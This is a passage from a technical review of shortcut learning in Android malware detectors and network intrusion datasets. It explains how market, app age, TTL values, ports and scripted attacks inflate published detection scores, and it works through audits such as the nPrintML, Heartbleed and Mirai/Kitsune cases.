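The experiment by Chow and colleagues helps separate these explanations. They collected 15,000 benign and 15,000 malicious apps from Google Play, and the same number of each from all other markets combined. From these apps they built several datasets, each with 20,000 apps for training and 5,000 for testing. In a "split" dataset, one class comes from Google Play and the other from elsewhere. The "reversed split" swaps the sources. The table gives F1 scores for DREBIN, MalScan (which analyses the graph of function calls) and HCC (a neural network that also learns from the names of malware families).

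| Training apps | Test apps | DREBIN | MalScan | HCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Play | Google Play | 0.776 | 0.841 | 0.813 |
| Other markets | Other markets | 0.658 | 0.614 | 0.782 |
| Google Play | Other markets | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.261 |
| Other markets | Google Play | 0.415 | 0.416 | 0.348 |
| Split | Split | 0.899 | 0.814 | 0.936 |
| Reversed split | Reversed split | 0.829 | 0.851 | 0.910 |
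| Split | Reversed split | 0.082 | 0.080 | 0.076 |
| Reversed split | Split | 0.142 | 0.140 | 0.107 |

One of the two splits must pair malware from Google Play with benign apps from other markets. If Google Play malware were just hard to detect, that split should have produced a low score. But DREBIN reached at least 0.829 on both splits, against 0.776 when everything came from Google Play. All five detectors also did better on Google Play alone than on the other markets alone, which is the opposite of what the vetting explanation predicts. (F1 depends on the benign apps as well, so this second comparison is the weaker one.)

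The last two rows are the most direct evidence. A detector trained on one split fails on the reversed split because the market now predicts the wrong label. Unfamiliar markets can't be the cause, because the detector saw apps from both groups of markets in training.

In the tests in the third and fourth rows, both classes came from the same market, so the detectors could not have used the market as a shortcut during training, yet they still transferred badly. Apps and malware themselves differ between markets, so a low score on another market is not enough to show that a detector learned a market shortcut. It is also unknown how much of DREBIN's 12-point loss of recall in the earlier experiment came from such a shortcut.

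### Old malware, new benign apps

Publishers rarely update malware collections after release, but anyone can download current benign apps from Google Play. *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2022) lists six papers that combined older malware with newer benign apps. One of them, DroidDeep, used malware from 2011 to 2017 and benign apps from 2020, and reported 99.5% accuracy.

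To test the effect of such a gap, Liu and colleagues drew 165,000 apps from AndroZoo, covering 2010 to 2020, and built five datasets with equal numbers of benign and malicious apps. The baseline used all the years for both classes. The other four had 9,000 apps per class, with each class drawn from a three-year period. In two of these, both classes came from the same period, to check whether a smaller dataset or a narrower range of years could raise the score by itself.

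They also used Android's documentation to mark features that Google had added, removed or declared obsolete. An app built before Google added a function is very unlikely to call it. The table gives DREBIN's accuracy, then the share of test apps for which the ten features that contributed most to the prediction included at least one added or removed feature.

| Malware from | Benign apps from | Accuracy | Added feature, malware | Added feature, benign | Removed feature, malware | Removed feature, benign |
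| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 0.924 | 33% | 49% | 83% | 37% |
| 2018–2020 | 2018–2020 | 0.926 | 14% | 11% | 90% | 37% |
| 2010–2012 | 2010–2012 | 0.954 | 48% | 67% | 35% | 16% |
| 2018–2020 | 2010–2012 | 0.991 | 93% | 10% | 30% | 43% |
| 2010–2012 | 2018–2020 | 0.993 | 18% | 90% | 84% | 25% |

The age gap cut the error rate to less than a fifth of the rate in either same-period control. With old malware and new benign apps, the other detectors that Liu and colleagues tested also scored above 0.98, including several that used only 154 permissions and function calls.

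The added features give the clearest explanation. They dominated the predictions for whichever class was newer, even when the periods were swapped. One of them, a component of Google's advertising library that dates from 2013, counted strongly towards "benign" when the benign apps were new and towards "malicious" when the malware was new, so it reflected an app's age rather than whether the app was malicious.

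The removed features are weaker evidence, although Liu and colleagues treat them as equally strong. A removed feature was among the top ten for 84% of the malware in the last row, but also for 90% in the second row, where there was no age gap. Malware authors may simply keep using old functions for longer.

These explanations can still fool an analyst. One of the removed features was the function getDeviceId, which returns a number that identifies the phone. It was strong evidence of malware when the malware was old, but weak evidence of a benign app when the benign apps were old. Spyware has an obvious use for this number, so an analyst who saw the function near the top of an explanation would probably take it as a sign that the detector had learned to recognise malicious behaviour.

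Liu and colleagues then tested each age-gap model on apps with the ages swapped. The model trained on old malware and new benign apps was 14% accurate on new malware and old benign apps, and the model trained on new malware and old benign apps was 10% accurate in the reverse test. Guessing would be 50% accurate. If the task had been to tell old apps from new ones, the same predictions would have been 86% and 90% accurate.

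The effect also grew with the size of the gap. When they used malware from 2010 throughout and moved the benign apps forward year by year, F1 tended to rise, whether malware made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the data. They did not control for the market. A random sample from AndroZoo has the imbalance shown earlier, which probably raised even the baseline accuracy of 0.924.

### Drift is a different problem

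Malware detectors also get worse over time, and papers often discuss this decline together with the age shortcut. An age shortcut can arise only when the year predicts the label in the dataset. It makes the published score too high, and collecting both classes from the same years removes it. Concept drift is a change in the apps themselves, meaning that P(X | Y, T), the distribution of features X among apps with label Y, depends on the year T. New malware families appear, Google replaces old functions, and developers adopt new libraries. Drift lowers the score on later apps even when the two classes are perfectly matched by year.

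Drift can leave a detector with no useful signal, which would push its accuracy on a balanced test towards 50%. Accuracy fell to 14% in the test on opposite periods, which a loss of signal alone doesn't explain. The detector must have learned a rule that would be 86% accurate on that test if its predictions were reversed.

*TESSERACT*, a 2019 study by Pendlebury and colleagues, made both problems widely known in malware research. Liu and colleagues recount that DREBIN's F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.58 when the study removed experimental biases. Chow and colleagues summarise its rules for a fair test: all training apps must be older than the test apps, both classes must come from the same time window, and malware should make up a realistic share of the test set, about 10%. The first rule makes drift visible, since a random split lets the detector train on apps newer than some of those it is tested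 on. The second prevents an age shortcut, and a paper can follow either of these two rules while breaking the other.

### Which features last?

Since 2025, two large datasets have let researchers follow drift over a much longer period. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected just over a million AndroZoo apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They aimed for the same number of benign and malicious apps each year and preserved the breakdown by month. They trained detectors on DREBIN-style features of apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year for testing. The figures below are for LightGBM, a model built from many decision trees.

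| | Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | 0.975 | 0.595 | 0.472 |
| Malware missed | 1.7% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| False-positive rate | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |

Nearly all of the decline comes from missed malware. Haque and colleagues suggest that false alarms stayed rare because benign apps change less. But in *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) compared each year's apps with those of 2013 and found that benign apps had changed more than malware. False alarms could still stay rare if the detector recognises features of old malware and calls everything else benign. It would then accept new benign apps however much they had changed, but it would also miss new malware without those features.

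Kamol and colleagues described each of 858,859 apps in three ways: by static features like DREBIN's, by its behaviour in a sandbox, and by its function-call graph. A LightGBM model trained on the static features of 2013 apps had an F1 of 0.916 on apps from 2014 and averaged 0.357 on apps from 2018 to 2025. Over the same periods, F1 fell from 0.915 to 0.298 with call-graph features and from 0.852 to 0.253 with sandbox behaviour. Static features also changed least compared with 2013, and call-graph features changed most.

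I would not read too much into that ranking of features, someone might object, and the objection has force. To measure change, Kamol and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and averaged it over all the features. For a yes/no feature this is just the difference between the shares of apps that have it:

KS = |p(year) − p(2013)|.

A feature that 1% of apps had in 2013 and none have today adds only 0.01 to the measured change, even if it used to identify a whole malware family. The call-graph features include counts and ratios, whose distributions can shift much further. The static vocabulary also comes entirely from 2013 apps. That is right for a fair test, but it means a permission introduced in 2017 adds nothing, even if half of all apps now request it.

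Only ten malware families appear in every year of LAMDA from 2013 to 2024. The features of most of them, including Airpush and SMSreg, changed little from year to year, but those of Umpay, Fakeapp and Dnotua changed sharply around 2017 and 2018. The features that mattered to the detector changed much more. Haque and colleagues listed the 100 features with the largest SHAP values each month, and consecutive lists shared only about 18 features (a distance close to 0.9). Some of this turnover may be noise, since each list was computed from 100 test apps.

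A feature can also stay stable over time without reflecting an app's behaviour. If apps from Google Play link to their store page for twelve years, the link is a stable sign of the market, and a detector trained to prefer time-invariant features would keep using it. LAMDA matches its classes by month but not by market, and Chow and colleagues say it leaves the biases they identified in place. The high score on LAMDA for 2013 and 2014 may therefore come partly from a market shortcut.

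Even matching apps by month depends on which date is used. The date inside an Android app is easy to forge, and Android's build tools have left it out by default since 2016. The alternative is the date when an app reached an archive or VirusTotal, but Chow and colleagues found that these dates don't reliably show when apps appeared on Google Play, and that old malware keeps resurfacing. In Raff and Kapoor's Windows data, the gap between compile date and arrival was typically much longer for malware than for benign files. If Android malware also arrives late, matching by arrival date would leave the malware older than the benign apps, the same mismatch that produced Liu and colleagues' 99% result.

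The training year also affects the score. On Transcendent, MalScan scored 0.42 in the year after training on 2015 apps and 0.83 in the year after training on 2017 apps. The main results for LAMDA and McNdroid each start from a single training period, so another starting year could give a different rate of decline.

Chow and colleagues also built datasets that avoid most of these problems. The datasets contain only Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023, dated by when they entered the store, and 10% of the apps are malware. DREBIN averaged 0.43 on them, compared with 0.88 on APIGraph, and the best of the five detectors reached 0.46. The newer datasets also include malware that only two engines flag, which is probably harder to detect, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the market.

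## How do TTL values, ports and addresses give attacks away in intrusion datasets?

A network packet carries traces of the machine that sent it. In most intrusion datasets, a few laboratory machines send all the attack traffic, so a detector can score well by recognising those machines. Many researchers delete the IP addresses, the most obvious clue, before training. TTL values and port numbers can give attacks away just as well, but researchers more often leave them in.

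### What a TTL value reveals

Each router that forwards a packet subtracts one from its TTL and discards the packet when the count reaches zero. The sender's operating system chooses the starting value. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) lists the common starting values as 64 for Linux and Mac systems, 128 for Windows and 255 for some network hardware.

Internet routes rarely have more than about 30 hops, so a receiver can usually infer a packet's starting TTL from the value that arrives. A packet that arrives with a TTL of 115 probably came from a Windows machine 13 hops away, since Windows starts at 128. Linux starts below 115, and a device that starts at 255 would have to be 140 hops away. A rule that separates attacks from benign traffic by TTL may therefore classify every flow in a dataset correctly while only identifying the senders.

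Some detectors read the TTL as eight separate bits, and then a single router makes a large difference.

| Sender | TTL on arrival | In binary | Bit worth 64 | Bit worth 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linux, no router crossed | 64 | 01000000 | 1 | 0 |
| Windows, no router crossed | 128 | 10000000 | 0 | 0 |
| Linux, one router crossed | 63 | 00111111 | 0 | 1 |
| Windows, one router crossed | 127 | 01111111 | 1 | 1 |

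For these two systems, the TTL bit worth 32 is 0 if the packet has crossed no router and 1 if it has crossed 1 to 32 routers, so this bit alone can distinguish local senders from distant ones.

### The DARPA recordings of 1999

TTL values gave attacks away in one of the earliest public intrusion datasets. In 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory recorded five weeks of simulated traffic for DARPA, the US defence research agency, and staged attacks in some of those weeks. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, reported that one of their own detectors caught many of the attacks because the hostile packets had TTL values one lower than those in the background traffic. They believe that different physical machines produced the two kinds of traffic, even when the packets carried the same IP address.

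To test how much such artifacts could help a detector, they wrote one that "could not possibly work". It examined only one byte of the first packet in each incoming TCP connection. It recorded the values of that byte during a week without attacks, then raised an alarm at any new value during two test weeks containing 177 attacks. They then repeated the experiment with real traffic from a university department's server mixed into both the training and the test weeks.

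| Byte examined | Attacks caught, simulated traffic | False alarms, simulated traffic | Attacks caught, mixed traffic | False alarms, mixed traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TTL | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Source address, third byte | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Destination port, high byte | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1,664 |
| TCP window size, high byte | 15 | 2 | 7 | 112 |
| TCP options, first three bytes (each) | 15 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

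A detector that checked only one byte of the source address caught 45% of the attacks in the simulated traffic. The top four systems in the official 1999 evaluation caught 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with up to 100 false alarms allowed.

Attacks stood out in the simulation because its traffic had so little variety. The simulated attack-free traffic had 29 different client addresses in 50,650 connection requests, or about one for every 1,750 requests. The real traffic had 24,924 in 210,297, or about one for every eight. The simulated packets used 9 TTL values and the real ones 177. Once real traffic had added nearly every possible value to the list of those already observed, few packets looked unusual.

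Mixing in real traffic can also hide genuine signs of an attack, so a lost detection did not necessarily rely on an artifact. Individual cases give stronger evidence of artifacts. On the simulated data, the detector flagged unfamiliar source addresses in attacks on public web and mail servers, where new visitors are normal. In the mixed traffic, source addresses still exposed only one attack, neptune, which forges addresses from unassigned ranges. That clue comes from the attacker's method and would exist outside the laboratory.

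### nPrintML and its 4,480 bits

The dataset CIC-IDS2017 has a similar fault. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) examined nPrintML, a published detector that had been extremely accurate on it. The detector receives the header bits of the first five packets in a flow. Each packet supplies 896 features, for a total of 4,480, as in the invented ten-host laboratory. Each feature is the bit's value, 1 or 0, or −1 if the bit doesn't exist, for example because the flow ended before the fifth packet. Software then selects and tunes a model.

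Jacobs and colleagues reproduced the published F1 of 0.999. They had developed Trustee, the tool used in the packing experiments, and with it they copied the model into a small decision tree with a fidelity of 0.999. The tree's top splits tested TTL bits, first the bit worth 32 in the first packet, then the bit worth 64 in the second packet.

The way the dataset was made explains this choice. All the attacks came from machines outside the recorded network, and the benign traffic came from machines inside it. Most attacks came from a Kali Linux machine, whose packets start at 64, while the distributed denial-of-service attack came from Windows 8.1, which starts at 128. If the attackers' packets crossed at least one router and the inside machines' packets crossed none, the bit worth 32 separates attacks from benign traffic, and the bit worth 64 then separates the Windows attack from the others.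 (The paper prints the binary forms of 64 and 128 one place off, as 00100000 and 01000000, which are 32 and 64.)

Jacobs and colleagues set the TTL bits to −1 and retrained the model, but this barely helped. They then removed the next most prominent features and repeated the process until only the TCP options were left. The model still had an F1 of 0.990.

TCP options are settings that the two ends of a connection exchange at the start, such as the largest segment each will accept. Operating systems choose and order them differently, so the options can identify a machine almost as well as its TTL can. Operating systems may not account for the whole 0.990, however, because some scanning tools write their own packets with unusual options, which are a real but easily changed trace of the tool. The remaining features also still showed how many packets a short flow contained, because every option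 bit of a missing packet is −1.

The model had learned to use missing packets. To recognise port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for open ports, the tree checked whether an option bit in the second packet was −1, meaning that there was no second packet. Most port scans in the nPrint researchers' version of the dataset consisted of a single packet from the attacker, but this was not true of the original recordings. The artifact therefore seems to have arisen during processing, after the laboratory had made the recordings.

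Jacobs and colleagues then tested the model on traffic from their campus, the University of California, Santa Barbara. They recorded about 12 hours of traffic and ran Suricata, an intrusion detection system that relies mainly on hand-written rules, on it. The test set had three groups: 1,344 flows that Suricata flagged as denial-of-service attempts, 1,366 that it flagged as port scans, and 1,337 that triggered no alert.

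| | Benign | Denial of service | Port scan | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 0.653 | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.256 |
| Recall | 0.806 | 0.000 | 0.143 | 0.315 |
| F1 | 0.722 | 0.000 | 0.130 | 0.282 |

Random guessing among the three classes would have scored about 0.33. The port scan column is the most informative, because Jacobs and colleagues could trace the failure to its cause. The rule about missing packets could not detect most scans on the campus network because they had a second packet. Attackers send this packet to reset the connection and avoid triggering the target's protection against floods of connection requests.

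The labels in this test come from another detector, Suricata, so its mistakes are treated as correct labels, just as antivirus engines' mistakes are in malware datasets. Some alerts were probably false, and some "benign" flows may have been attacks that no rule covered. Labelling errors can't easily explain why the model recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows, since Suricata would have had to mislabel nearly all of them. A stronger objection is that the two datasets may contain different attacks under the same name. Jacobs and colleagues had not expected the model to work on real traffic.

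### One field at a time

A detector can learn a shortcut from a single ordinary field. In *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022) trained small random forests on ten datasets using only the destination port, the number that identifies which service the sender wants, such as 22 for SSH remote login or 443 for encrypted web pages. They gave the two classes equal weight, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

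| Dataset | Whole dataset | Lowest subset | Highest subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIDDS-002 | 96.3% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 91.8% | 94.5% | 99.6% |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 91.7% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| NSL-KDD | 90.0% | – | – |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 89.7% | 55.2% | 100% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 75.7% | – | – |
| CIC-DoS2017 | 71.6% | – | – |
| CIDDS-001 | 71.2% | 70.7% | 89.7% |
| CTU-13 | 70.6% | 71.1% | 99.2% |
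| ISCX-IDS2012 | 66.3% | 57.9% | 100% |

NSL-KDD, which descends from the 1998 DARPA recordings, has a "service" field instead of a port. Accuracy was 90.0% on a random split and 75.4% on the publishers' test set, which includes attacks on other services.

The port gives attacks away in two opposite situations. In a port scan, the attacker tries many ports while the simulated users visit only a few, so any unusual port means an attack. In password guessing, all the attempts go to one service that the simulated users hardly touch. The port is much less useful when attackers and users want the same service. In CIC-DoS2017, nearly all the attacks targeted port 80, which the simulated users also visited. The forest caught every attack but also flagged about 57% of the benign traffic. Its accuracy of roughly 72% is the average of 100% on attacks and 43% on benign traffic.

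Even the better-scoring models would not be usable detectors. On CIC-IDS2017, the port-only model caught 99% of the attacks but wrongly flagged about 15% of the benign flows. But a model that also used other features could easily correct those errors, and much of its published score would still depend on the port.

D'hooge and colleagues also tested the other fields that describe a connection's endpoints and timing:

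- Source addresses often gave perfect accuracy, because each machine in a testbed is either an attacker or a target throughout.
- Destination addresses were 60% to over 99% accurate.
- Source ports were 60% to over 90% accurate. The sender's operating system picks them, and it has its own range: on the researchers' machines, 32768 to 60999 for Linux and 1025 to 65535 for Windows.
- Timestamps were about 70% accurate on UNSW-NB15 and at least 85% on the other datasets that had them, because the models learned when the attacks took place.

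Addresses and timestamps predict attacks so well because a model can use them to reconstruct the labelling rule. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that dataset builders commonly label flows by the time of the attack and the addresses of the attacker and victim. Deleting these fields isn't always enough. Some of the papers that D'hooge and colleagues reviewed removed the addresses but kept features calculated by grouping flows by address.

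### Is the destination port a legitimate feature?

D'hooge and colleagues recommend dropping the destination port along with the rest of these fields, and they want reviewers to send back papers that keep any of them. Many researchers would object to losing the port, because attackers who guess SSH passwords connect to the SSH port, and exploits for mail servers go to the ports those servers use.

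*Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) defends using the port as a feature. The port has an importance of about 0.18 in its model for CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which the paper attributes to the fact that password guessing tends to concentrate on ports such as 22 and 3389, while web attacks tend to use 80 and 443. *Explainable AI-Driven Cyber Risk Analytics and Model Reliability Assessment for Intelligent Governance* (2026) argues that the port provides context that helps a model distinguish abnormal activity on a service from legitimate use.

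Port 22 carries administrators' logins as well as password guessing, so the port alone can't separate attacks from benign traffic. Jacobs and colleagues extracted a decision tree from a CIC-IDS2017 detector, and the tree identified two password-guessing attacks by ports 21 and 22. In a company whose administrators log in over SSH all day, that rule would raise an alarm at every login.

The argument about context is better. Suppose an invented dataset has equal numbers of flows in each of these four groups:

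| | 5 connections a minute | 50 connections a minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Port 22 | Administrator | Password guessing |
| Port 443 | Infected machine contacting its controller | Ordinary browsing |

D'hooge and colleagues argue that if dataset builders balanced attacks and benign traffic on every port, the port would carry no information and they could leave it out. That is true of the port by itself, but not necessarily of the port in combination with other features. For example, a classifier can be right half the time using either the port or the connection rate alone, yet always right using both.

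Their advice is still sound for the existing datasets. They tested ten and found the balance they describe in only a few places, such as the infiltration attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where predicting from the port was 55% to 64% accurate. They also propose that publishers leave these fields out of new datasets altogether, but then nobody could repeat the audit by Flood and colleagues on those datasets, because it grouped flows partly by destination port. Publishers could instead keep the fields for auditing and mark them as unsuitable for training.

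### Are these fields still in use?

These fields are still easy to obtain. Goldschmidt and Chudá list timestamps, addresses and ports among the common features of flow datasets, and found that several newer datasets take their features from CICFlowMeter, the tool used to produce CIC-IDS2017. *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP* (Wu, 2026) calls CICFlowMeter's feature set the de facto standard in flow research. The IoT dataset audited in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) has 98 attributes per flow, including IP and MAC addresses, ports and timestamps.

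Researchers also continue to train on these fields. D'hooge and colleagues listed 29 papers published between 2013 and 2021 that had kept at least one of them, some with more than 100 citations. They searched for examples, so the list does not show how common the practice was. Nor do the two papers from 2026 that defend using the destination port. Both appeared four years after the warning and used recordings from 2017 and 2018.

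Other recent papers address the problem in different ways. *Self-Supervised Transformer-based Contrastive Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) removes addresses and ports, keeping only each packet's direction, and excludes the TTL because it reveals the distance from the source. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* flags the TTL as a suspected shortcut and tests the effect of removing it.

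*Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) keeps three TTL features in its random forest for UNSW-NB15. They account for about a third of the total importance, which the paper calls a possible sign of shortcut learning. Without them, F1 fell only from 0.971 to 0.968. This could mean that the forest had learned enough about attacks to do without the TTL, or that, like nPrintML, it had identified the same machines through other features.

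## What happens when every attack in the dataset was scripted in the same way?

Addresses and TTL values mostly identify the machine that sent a packet. Other features, such as packet sizes and the pauses between packets, describe the attack itself, so researchers have better reason to keep them. But laboratories often run each attack with one tool, one configuration and one target, so researchers can't tell from the recordings whether a feature is typical of the attack or specific to that run.

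The botnet traffic in CIC-IDS2017 is a simple case. Yan and colleagues detected it with 88.57% recall and 93.34% precision by searching only for three consecutive packet lengths of 60, 182 and 60 bytes. The packets are real botnet traffic, but a single lost packet would break the pattern.

### Heartbleed on connections that stayed open

Heartbleed is a flaw in older versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Either computer on an encrypted connection can send a "heartbeat" message to check that the other is still there. The sender states the message's length, and the receiver sends the message back. An attacker states a length far greater than the real one, and a vulnerable server fills the rest of its reply with whatever is next to the message in memory, which may include passwords. An unusually large reply is therefore a real sign of the attack.

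Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest on the 78 flow features of CIC-IDS2017 to classify traffic as benign or as one of 13 kinds of attack. The quarter of the flows they set aside for testing included about 680,000 from distributed denial-of-service attacks but only 3 from Heartbleed. After they balanced the training data by repeating flows from the rare classes, the forest identified Heartbleed with an F1 of 1.0.

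They then used Trustee to copy the forest into a decision tree. The tree had 899 nodes, so they kept only its main branches. Its top rule classified a flow as Heartbleed if the server's largest packet exceeded about 12,000 bytes. When they removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets separated Heartbleed almost as well. The recordings showed that the attacker had never closed the connection between heartbeat messages, so the totals became very large.

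To test the forest, Jacobs and colleagues ran 1,000 new attacks with the same tool but closed each connection once the server had leaked its data. The largest packets were about the same size as before, but the timing totals were much smaller. The forest detected none of the attacks, so its F1 fell to 0.

The surrogate tree's top rule would have led an analyst to expect the forest to catch the new attacks, because their replies were still large. The forest missed them, so it did not rely on large replies alone. Its trees use different features, and several features in this dataset separated Heartbleed from everything else. A surrogate needs only one of them to reproduce the forest's answers on the original flows. Its fidelity of 0.99 was measured on that kind of flow, so it is weak evidence of how well the surrogate matches the forest on connections that close.

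The experiment doesn't quite support Jacobs and colleagues' conclusion that the forest had learned nothing that reflects what experts know about Heartbleed. Some of the trees may have used the large replies and been outvoted. The researchers also report no control group of new attacks that left the connection open, so other differences between the old and new recordings may have contributed to the failure. And we can't tell from an F1 of 0 for Heartbleed whether the forest classified the new flows as benign or as another attack, which would still have raised an alarm.

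The original score was weak evidence in any case. Flood and colleagues found that in 72.7% of the Heartbleed flows, which would be 8 out of 11, the attacker had sent exactly 7,920 bytes. The remaining variation came from network faults, and once they had corrected the data, every flow had that value. Creating artificial examples does not help here. SMOTE, a common method, picks a point between two similar examples a and b:

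new value = a + λ(b − a), with λ between 0 and 1.

If a and b are both 7,920, every new value is also 7,920. The test flows therefore showed only that the forest could recognise the same attack again.

### Traffic volume in the Mirai recording

Heartbleed's large reply was a real sign of the attack and could be distinguished from the open connection, which was incidental. Mirai is malware that infects cameras and other connected devices, scans for more devices to infect, and uses them to flood a target with traffic. Its case is harder because the suspected artifact is the amount of traffic, and Mirai really does produce a lot of it.

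The recording covers about two hours on a small network with nine such devices and three PCs. Its makers used it to evaluate Kitsune, a detector made of autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to reproduce their own input. Kitsune trains on benign traffic only. For each packet, it calculates 115 statistics about recent traffic, tries to reproduce them, and treats a large error as an anomaly.

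Traffic averages about 29 packets a second in the first 70 minutes (about 120,000 packets) and more than 200 a second in the last 50 minutes (about 640,000 packets). Arp and colleagues also noticed that all benign activity seems to stop when the attack begins, although the network still had a dozen devices. They suspect that somebody merged separate recordings. Jacobs and colleagues describe the later traffic as a mixture of benign and attack packets, so the labels may instead mark everything after the start of the attack as malicious.

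Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune with a boxplot, a textbook method for finding outliers. They counted the packets in a sliding 10-second window and calculated two limits from a period of clean traffic:

lower limit = Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1), upper limit = Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1),

where a quarter of the clean windows have counts below Q1 and a quarter have counts above Q3. With invented values of 250 for Q1 and 330 for Q3, the limits would be 130 and 450. The attack averages more than 2,000 packets per window, so it would be hard to miss.

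At a false-positive rate of 0.001, the boxplot had a recall of 0.996 and Kitsune had 0.882. With no false positives allowed, the boxplot's recall was still 0.996 and Kitsune's was 0.873. A single count was enough to detect this attack, so this recording is not evidence that a detector as complex as Kitsune is needed. But the boxplot's success does not show that Kitsune itself relied on volume.

Jacobs and colleagues provided that evidence. Their surrogate tree for Kitsune split mainly on running packet counts for each sender, over windows of about a minute and 1.5 seconds. They then altered the recording. The infected devices had been sending floods of ARP requests, which ask which device on the local network has a given address. The researchers spaced these requests out to keep the traffic below a randomly varying limit, and made three versions, with limits of 10 to 50, 30 to 70 and 50 to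 90 packets a second. They left the packets in their original order. Kitsune's anomaly scores fell with the volume of traffic, down to the level of benign traffic. (Some benign packets also received unusually high scores, probably because Kitsune calculates its features from everything it has recently received.)

Traffic volume is a valid signal rather than a shortcut for detecting a flood, since a flood is by definition a large volume of traffic. It is much less reliable for detecting a Mirai infection. The recording combines a very noisy scan with a flood on a nearly silent network, while Arp and colleagues expect a real attack to make up only a tiny share of the traffic. An infected camera that scans slowly, or one on a busy company network, might not change the total noticeably.

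Kitsune also doesn't fit the usual description of shortcut learning. Its training data contained no attacks, so it could not have learned to associate high volume with the label "attack". It learned what low-volume traffic looks like and flagged the increase in volume, as an anomaly detector should. The artifact is in the test data, where high volume and malicious activity coincide almost perfectly. It is fairer to say that the recording made detection too easy than that Kitsune learned the wrong thing.

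A slower scan also finds fewer devices, so a volume detector that forces attackers to slow down is still useful, as long as nobody advertises it as a detector of Mirai in general. Both research teams say their results do not show that Kitsune is unfit for detecting other attacks.

### An audit of seven datasets

Heartbleed and Mirai are two cases that researchers happened to examine closely. Flood and colleagues audited seven datasets and sorted the faults they found into six types, which they call "bad smells", a programmers' term for signs that something may be wrong with a design. The table gives an example of each type and the automatic measure they developed for it.

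| Fault | Example | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor diversity | All denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 request the same web page | Average similarity between flows in the same cluster |
| Traffic collapse | Password guessing against a closed port | Largest share of near-identical pairs in any cluster |
| Highly dependent features | TTL values that reveal the operating system in UNSW-NB15 | Best F1 that a random forest reaches with one feature |
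| Wrong labels | Ordinary page requests labelled as SQL injection in CIC-IDS2017 | Share of flows whose four nearest neighbours mostly have another label (ties count) |
| Unclear ground truth | Background DNS lookups labelled as attacks in ToN-IoT | Share of flows sent to the ports of common background services |
| Artificial diversity | A TCP retransmission rate above 15% in CIC-IDS2017 | Comparison with a normal rate of at most about 3% |

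For the first two measures, they grouped similar flows into clusters and drew random pairs from each cluster. The similarity of two flows with feature lists A and B is

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| |B|),

and a pair counts as near-identical above 0.95. The next table shows the results for some of the classes.

| Attack class | Average similarity | Near-identical pairs | Best single-feature F1 | Possible wrong labels |
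| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIC-IDS2017, DoS Hulk | 0.98 | 98% | 1.00 | 0% |
| CIC-IDS2017, SSH password guessing | 1.00 | 100% | 0.98 | 0% |
| CIC-IDS2017, infiltration | 0.92 | 65% | 0.75 | 81% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, SSH password guessing | 0.99 | 99% | 1.00 | 0% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, SlowHTTPTest | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 | 56% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, infiltration | 0.67 | 32% | 0.63 | 65% |
| UNSW-NB15, exploits | 0.89 | 41% | 0.88 | 10% |

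In the CIC-IDS2017 dataset, Hulk and the other denial-of-service tools all requested the Apache web server's default page. For 97% of these flows, the server's reply was within 1% of 11,595 bytes, a size that did not occur in benign traffic. A detector trained on this data can learn to recognize attacks by this size, then fail when an attacker requests a different page.

Comparing the two CIC datasets can test whether a strong feature is a property of the attack. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the initial TCP window size identified Hulk almost perfectly. CIC-IDS2017 includes the same attack and feature, but there the one-feature forest classified no Hulk flows correctly.

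Flood and colleagues' measure also flagged more than half of the SlowHTTPTest class, a slow attack on a web server, because its flows resembled those labelled as FTP password guessing. The two attacks should not look alike if both ran properly, and the researchers found that the FTP attack had gone to a closed port. Goldschmidt and Chudá cite related work, which found that many attacks in public denial-of-service data did not achieve their purpose or assumed unrealistic server settings.

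These measures are only warning signs. Cosine similarity ignores magnitude, so it treats two flows as identical even if one's scaled features are all twice the other's. A high single-feature F1 can be legitimate, as when traffic volume is used to detect a flood. The list of background ports produced about 20% false positives on CTU-13, where some of the malware did use DNS. The comparison with general anomaly datasets makes the results more convincing, because the measures that apply to both kinds of dataset flagged the network classes three times as often as the general ones.

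Uniform attacks can also make a complicated detector look necessary. LUCID uses ten features from each of a flow's first packets, so ten packets give it 100 values. Flood and colleagues replaced these with three totals (TCP size, packet size and duration) and trained a random forest on the denial-of-service traffic in CIC-IDS2017. Both detectors were 99.7% accurate. As with the boxplot, this result doesn't show how well LUCID would do on more varied attacks.

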